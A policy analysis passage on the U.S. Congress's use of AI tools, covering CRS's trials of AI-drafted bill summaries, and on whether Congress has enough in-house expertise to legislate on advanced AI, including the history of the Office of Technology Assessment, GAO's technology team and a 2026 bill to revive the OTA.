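The standard was also high, since a summary had to be accurate, coherent, relevant and objective enough to publish, and a good one also explains how the bill would change existing law. That is the right standard for a page that both parties and the public rely on, but a draft with one sentence to correct would presumably have failed along with one that misread the whole bill. CRS could have learned more by comparing how long its analysts take to correct AI drafts with how long they take to write summaries from scratch. That would show whether AI could reduce the backlog, even if no draft was ready to publish.

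CRS has since turned to the steps before and after a summary is written, and plans seven uses of AI in producing summaries. One would identify bills about to reach the House or Senate floor, so that analysts can summarize those first. Donfried asked for $1.6 million a year, which would pay for five data scientists and AI developers. The Library separately wants $5.4 million for an AI platform on which CRS could use confidential congressional data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). In fiscal 2027, CRS and the Library also plan to test five commercial products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot.

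Wilson had criticized the Library's request in March, before Donfried announced the results. Robert Newlen, the acting Librarian of Congress, had told appropriators that CRS could not accept a single hallucination, a false statement that an AI model presents as fact. Wilson called this a policy of "100 percent accuracy or nothing." She argued that no AI system could meet that standard, so the platform would go unused while the technology advanced.

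Wilson is right that buyers shouldn't require a tool never to make mistakes. But CRS has good reason to be cautious. Members use its work because they trust it, and a few invented citations could damage that trust for years. CRS can address both concerns by allowing AI mistakes in drafts and sorting, where an analyst will catch them, and keeping its strict standard for what it sends to Congress or publishes. Its new plans partly follow this approach. Donfried was more guarded about analysis. She told members she was "not confident in the accuracy of AI models to produce analysis for you," according to the Committee on House Administration, and advised them to ask CRS first.

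### Bias, unchecked text and ownership

Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, worried at the June hearing that chatbots might give partisan answers. A biased summary is harder to catch than a false citation, because every sentence can be true while the choice of what to include favors one side. CRS's test included objectivity, but Donfried's overall figure does not separate biased summaries from inaccurate ones.

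Staff can also send out AI text without reading it properly. FedScoop reported that an amendment summary from Rep. Anna Paulina Luna's office reached the House Rules Committee with the words "Claude responded" still in it, and that Luna later said, the day before the hearing, that "most staff" use AI. The leftover words were harmless and easy to spot, but a wrong description of the amendment would have been harder to notice.

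Opinions also differ on who should own the tools. Wilson prefers commercial products on short contracts to custom models. Newlen wants the Library to have its own platform, and Donfried told Bice that CRS could use it to train a model on legislative data. Mia would be the House's own agent. Lorelei Kelly of the Public Good Group asked appropriators to fund public-interest AI tools for Congress, according to the American Governance Institute's *Legislative branch appropriations documents*.

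Congress should probably buy the underlying models, since it cannot match the companies that make them, but keep control of its own data. If the House keeps its records in open formats and controls who can read the private ones, it can replace Copilot with a competitor's product fairly easily. Switching will be expensive if its records and working methods become tied to one company's software, and that company will be able to charge more. Schuman's data map and Wilson's short contracts would help prevent this.

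### The fiscal 2027 bill and the next House rules

The House Appropriations Committee approved its fiscal 2027 bill for the legislative branch, H.R. 9010, 34 to 28 on May 20, 2026. The Congressional Research Service lists 18 amendments from that meeting, and none would have created C-TECH, paid for the AI trials or sped up security reviews. But the chair's package of changes added language about a project to improve the House's system for managing correspondence to the committee's report, H.Rept. 119-666. By July 30, the full House had not voted on the bill, and the Senate Appropriations Committee had not approved its own version.

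As drafted in April, the bill was in total more than $1.2 billion below the legislative branch's request, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026). In *Testimony Related to Future-Proofing Congress*, Stewart had asked on POPVOX Foundation's behalf for $10 million for the Modernization Initiatives Account, the same amount the Bipartisan Policy Center requested. Bice wants to pay for Mia from that account, where it would compete with other projects. After the July hearing on legislative data, First Branch Forecast wrote that the bill mostly left out the investments discussed there, including the Library's AI platform and a coordinator for the Data Task Force.

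The committee provided $50 million more for members' office budgets, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. Offices can spend that money on AI tools, but it will not pay for shared training or faster reviews.

The AI passage in the House rules covers only the Congress that ends in January 2027, so the next House will have to decide whether to renew it. The Modernization Subcommittee's call for ideas in August 2026 gave outside groups an early chance to suggest changes. An obvious change would be a deadline for security reviews, since POPVOX Foundation had no way under the current passage to insist on an answer about its chatbot.

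## Does Congress have the in-house expertise to write laws on advanced AI?

Congress probably has too little in-house expertise to write laws on advanced AI, though the evidence for this is more testimony than measurement. Critics say that members draft AI laws with few technical staff of their own, so AI companies, lobbyists and fellows from outside organizations supply much of the knowledge. Members already receive plenty of information, but critics think they need more congressional staff who can tell when a company's account is wrong or incomplete. C-TECH would do little about this, because it would train staff to use AI and would not assess the technology.

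### Testimony and measurement

Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, says congressional staff increasingly come to him because their boss wants to do something on AI and has given them no other direction. He sees "a dearth of technical talent overall, but especially on the right," according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* (2026). Kosar told Transformer that members need a broker who can help them "understand what they're not being told." Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Politico that "we need to dramatically increase the base knowledge of Congress," as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026).

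Hammond and Kosar know Congress well, but neither is neutral. Hammond's organization runs a fellowship that trains conservative staff in AI policy, and Kosar was already arguing for a new Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 2018. Neither gave a count of the staff who understand the technology.

The lobbying figures are more reliable. Transformer reported from company disclosures that in 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI a combined $6 million. These totals include lobbying on matters unrelated to AI. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) reports that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. That is more than 350 lobbyists. These figures measure how hard companies try to persuade Congress, but not how much members depend on those companies.

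Staff numbers are more relevant evidence. *The Congressional Futures Office* (Tudor and Warner, 2019) reports that committee staff fell by 35% between 1985 and 2015, and the staff of the House and Senate science committees by 42%. But these figures predate ChatGPT by years, and they count people rather than skills. A survey of committee staff's technical training would test the criticism directly, as would a study of how often AI bills reuse companies' wording.

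Lobbyists for AI companies have been circulating draft bills, the Federation of American Scientists reported in October 2026. One would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. To judge that clause, a staffer has to know whether anyone can demonstrate such a risk before a model's release. If existing tests can rarely do so, the government could almost never use the power.

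Senate staff are also not allowed to use the more advanced tools at the center of the debate on AI safety, though they may use chatbots such as ChatGPT, according to McDaniel (2026), in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most*. Using the advanced tools would help staff notice when a witness exaggerates what the tools can do, even if it would not make anyone an expert.

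### The 270-page draft

In June 2026, Reps. Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) and Lori Trahan (D-Mass.) released the Great American AI Act, a draft framework of nearly 270 pages for governing the most capable AI models. This bipartisan draft strongly suggests that Congress has some capacity to legislate on advanced AI.

The draft is weaker evidence about Congress as a whole. It does not show who supplied the technical judgments, or whether other members' staff can assess them. Its length also proves little, because a long bill no longer takes much expertise to produce. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) reports that House staff now draft bills with Claude and ChatGPT, and that congressional lawyers say fixing those drafts takes longer than writing a bill themselves. Nothing suggests that Obernolte and Trahan worked this way. A better test of Congress's expertise would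 be whether staff who didn't work on the draft could find where its definitions fail.

Obernolte himself seems to think Congress needs more help. Four months after releasing the draft, he co-sponsored a bill to bring back the OTA.

### How the OTA worked

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 mainly because it was tired of relying on the executive branch. The experts who testified for a new technology program often worked for the agency that would spend the money. Rep. Chuck Mosher complained that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies," according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020).

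A study by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) usually began with a request from a committee chair, who could act alone or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The OTA's board and its director could also start one. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, sat on the board. The staff, whom Congress capped at 143 for most of the office's last decade, hired contractors and assembled panels of experts and interest groups with opposing views. The report set out the options and their likely effects without recommending one.

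The office produced about 750 publications in 23 years. The total includes background papers, memoranda and workshop proceedings, though people often call them all reports. Its budget reached $21.3 million in fiscal 1995, which members rounded up to $22 million in debate. By the early 1990s a typical full assessment took 18 months and cost $500,000 in direct expenses, according to Tudor and Warner.

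### Why Congress closed it

In 1995 a new Republican majority under Speaker Newt Gingrich wanted to shrink the government and began with Congress's own agencies. Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill in the House, admitted that the OTA had "done a good job" but argued that CRS and GAO could do the same work. Rep. Amo Houghton, also a Republican, proposed moving most of the OTA's analysts and money to CRS. The final law funded only the OTA's orderly closure. Congress never repealed the OTA's statute, so it could legally revive the office just by funding it.

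Critics also thought the office was slow. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House Science Committee, wrote in 2001 that its reports often arrived well after Congress had decided. Supporters reply that the staff also gave briefings, testified and wrote short memoranda while the long studies were under way. Germany's experience suggests the delay is avoidable. Its parliament kept its equivalent of the OTA and published a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT came out, according to Transformer.

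The charge of bias came mostly from conservatives and mostly concerned missile defense. In 1984 the Pentagon asked the OTA to withdraw a paper that cast doubt on President Reagan's plan for a missile shield, and the OTA refused. A paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some of the office's staff of trying to discredit the plan but praised the office's quality controls. But Sen. Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican who sat on the OTA's board, defended the office in the 1995 debate.

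Critics had better grounds to complain about how the OTA's studies began than about the missile paper. Democrats controlled the House, and so chaired its committees, until the OTA's final year. Tudor and Warner found that about a quarter of the studies went to committees whose chairs sat on the OTA's board. An evenly split board could keep a report fair and still leave most Republicans, and most rank-and-file Democrats, with little say over what the office studied.

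### GAO's technology team and its budget

GAO set up its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team in 2019, at Congress's direction, with 49 staff and plans for 140. It now has more than 100. GAO published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019 and close to 40 more in the six years after the team began, according to *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025). The team also writes two-page explainers, including one on AI agents, and advises members and staff informally. Sterling Thomas, GAO's chief scientist, says its services "meet almost any congressional S&T need."

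Packard's argument about duplication is therefore stronger now than when he made it. In 1995, Grassley noted, 4% of GAO's staff had doctorates, compared with 58% at the OTA. But GAO is still mainly an auditor, and most of its work reviews how programs have performed. In 2019 a Senate staffer working on facial recognition told Tudor and Warner that GAO would need at least six to eight months just to staff a study, so the staffer was doing the research alone. GAO's team was new then and may be faster today; Kosar calls it "better than nothing." CRS answers quickly, but it has to cover every subject before Congress, and its analysts mostly summarize published work. Neither agency is set up to tell a committee within days what a technical definition in a bill would cover.

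The team also depends on GAO's budget, which has become part of a larger fight. GAO has accused the Trump administration of breaking budget laws, and the White House budget office disputes GAO's authority to make that judgment. House Republicans proposed cutting GAO's budget by 49% for fiscal 2026. Gene Dodaro, then GAO's head, warned in June 2025 that the cut would mean 63% fewer staff and less investment in science and technology work. Congress did not enact it, and GAO received roughly $812 million for the year.

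In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee voted for a smaller cut of 25% for fiscal 2027, which would leave GAO with about $610 million. The Senate's November 12 draft would instead raise GAO's funding by nearly 6%, to $860 million, according to *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (Heller, 2026). The two chambers had not agreed by early December, and temporary funding was due to run out on December 11.

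Schuman wants a technology office with its own budget line, partly because of GAO's troubles. That would keep the office out of fights over GAO's audits, but Congress could still cut its funding to zero, as it did with the OTA, which also had its own budget line.

### Committee staff, fellows and pay

Committee staff draft bills and prepare members to question witnesses, so an expert hired there could affect a law more directly than the author of a report. Tudor and Warner make the related argument that Congress's main problem is a lack of "absorptive capacity", the ability to recognize useful knowledge and apply it. Lobbyists, more than 1,800 think tanks and CRS already send staff more than they can read, and another agency that writes long reports would add to that volume. Tudor and Warner proposed a new office inside Congress that would, among other things, give rapid technical comments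 on draft bills.

Committee staff work for one party's members, and a chair who dislikes their advice can ignore it or hire someone else. Staff can improve a bill, but this doesn't give the two parties a shared set of facts.

Salaries are another obstacle. AI companies offer pay and stock that Congress cannot match, so many of the best-informed people work for firms that its laws would regulate. Hammond cites Nvidia, which employs many chip experts but has an obvious interest in the rules on chip sales. Kosar answers that Congress only needs people who know much more than the average legislator, not people at the cutting edge. That is probably true for most of the work, such as spotting a loophole in a definition. Judging whether a safety test would catch a dangerous model is harder, and Congress might have to pay more for people who can do it. Britain exempted its AI Security Institute from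 the usual civil service pay limits for this reason.

Fellowships avoid the pay problem because an outside organization finds and supports the expert. TechCongress and the Horizon Fellowship both work this way, with Horizon placing specialists in emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies. Fellows can start helping an office quickly, but their posts are temporary, and critics say too many of the programs have links to the technology industry. Kosar thinks the fellowships are good overall, especially when fellows stay in government, but he asks why Congress relies on the private sector for people it could hire itself.

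### The bill of October 2026

The Select Committee recommended restoring the OTA, but Congress has never funded the restoration. The House approved $6 million for it in 2019, but the final spending law for fiscal 2020 left the money out. In its last two years, the committee backed GAO's team instead.

Rep. Mark Takano, a California Democrat, has tried since 2019 to revive the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) as the Congressional Office of Technology. His first bill would have let any member request an assessment and made the final products public, according to *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*, from AIP's FYI. Letting every member make requests would answer the complaint that the OTA served a few committee chairs, but someone would then have to choose among requests from 535 members.

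Takano introduced the latest version, H.R. 10946, on October 29, 2026, with Obernolte and the Democrats Don Beyer, Sean Casten and Bill Foster. It would require the office to answer questions within two weeks and to coordinate with GAO and CRS to avoid duplicating work. Scientists and engineers could join for up to a year while on leave from universities, research groups or industry. The bill specifies no funding, according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026). The office would also produce longer assessments, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*.

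The two-week deadline is a response to the old complaint about speed, and Takano says members would get feedback on legislation, which the OTA's long studies were badly suited to give. The one-year posts are riskier because someone on leave from an AI company would be advising Congress on rules for an employer they expect to return to, and a university researcher might leave just after learning how a committee works. The office would need permanent staff and strict conflict-of-interest rules to make these posts work.

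No action on the bill had been reported by early December. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### What each remedy would cost

The remedies do different jobs, so Congress could reasonably choose more than one.

| Remedy | Main task | Speed | Cost | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revived OTA | Long assessments and answers to members' questions | Two weeks for an answer under H.R. 10946; an old OTA assessment took about 18 months | $6 million requested; Zach Graves estimates about $100 million | The old board was evenly split; experts on leave from industry could have conflicts |
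| GAO's technology team | Assessments, explainers and audits of science programs | Quick for explainers, months for studies | Part of GAO's budget | Nonpartisan, but exposed to fights over GAO |
| More committee staff | Drafting bills and preparing hearings | Days | Depends on how many Congress hires | Answer to one party's members |
| Fellowships | Technical help for one office | Days, once a fellow arrives | Little for Congress where outside funders pay | Depends on the funder |

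The $6 million that 34 House Democrats requested in May 2025 to revive the OTA would fund a much smaller office than the original. The old office's $22 million budget is worth about $45 million today, according to Transformer, and Graves thinks an equivalent office would now cost closer to $100 million. At the old office's spending per staff position, $6 million would pay for about 19 people. They could answer questions and comment on a few important bills, but they could not also run a program of major assessments in AI, biotechnology and energy. Even if supporters see $6 million as a start, they risk creating an office too small to be useful and then having to defend its record.

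Even the larger figure is only about 2% of the Senate's $5.3 billion draft bill for the legislative branch, and half of what the House committee wants to cut from GAO.

### Do members want the expertise?

Kosar points out that Congress can make its support agencies any size it likes and has chosen not to expand them. Voters often think Congress has too many staff, so few members want to campaign for more. Tudor and Warner add that parties often use technical analysis to defend positions they already hold, and that party leaders increasingly write major bills without the committees where members would normally hear from experts.

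Erica Goldman, who supports the new bill, similarly writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) that the OTA closed because too few members ever used it. This fits the 1995 debate fairly well. Packard could praise the office and still abolish it, presumably because most of his colleagues would not miss it.

Hammond's visitors and Obernolte's support for the bill suggest that AI has increased demand for help, but it is less clear that members want a permanent office that might contradict them. Takano's 2019 bill had 52 sponsors, including one Republican, according to LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2019). The 2023 version had 11, all Democrats. The new bill began with five and has had little time to attract more. Democrats failed to restore the office when they controlled the House from 2019 to 2022, so their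 return to power in January may not be enough to bring it back.

A new office would also need time to earn trust. By 1977 the Office of Technology Assessment's first director had resigned, its board's Republican vice chair had quit, and board members had their own aides working inside the office. It took most of a decade to earn a reputation for fairness, partly by keeping the board out of hiring. A new office would have to advise on major AI bills much sooner than that. Answering ordinary members' questions quickly might help it survive more than writing long assessments would, because more of Congress would have a reason to defend its budget.
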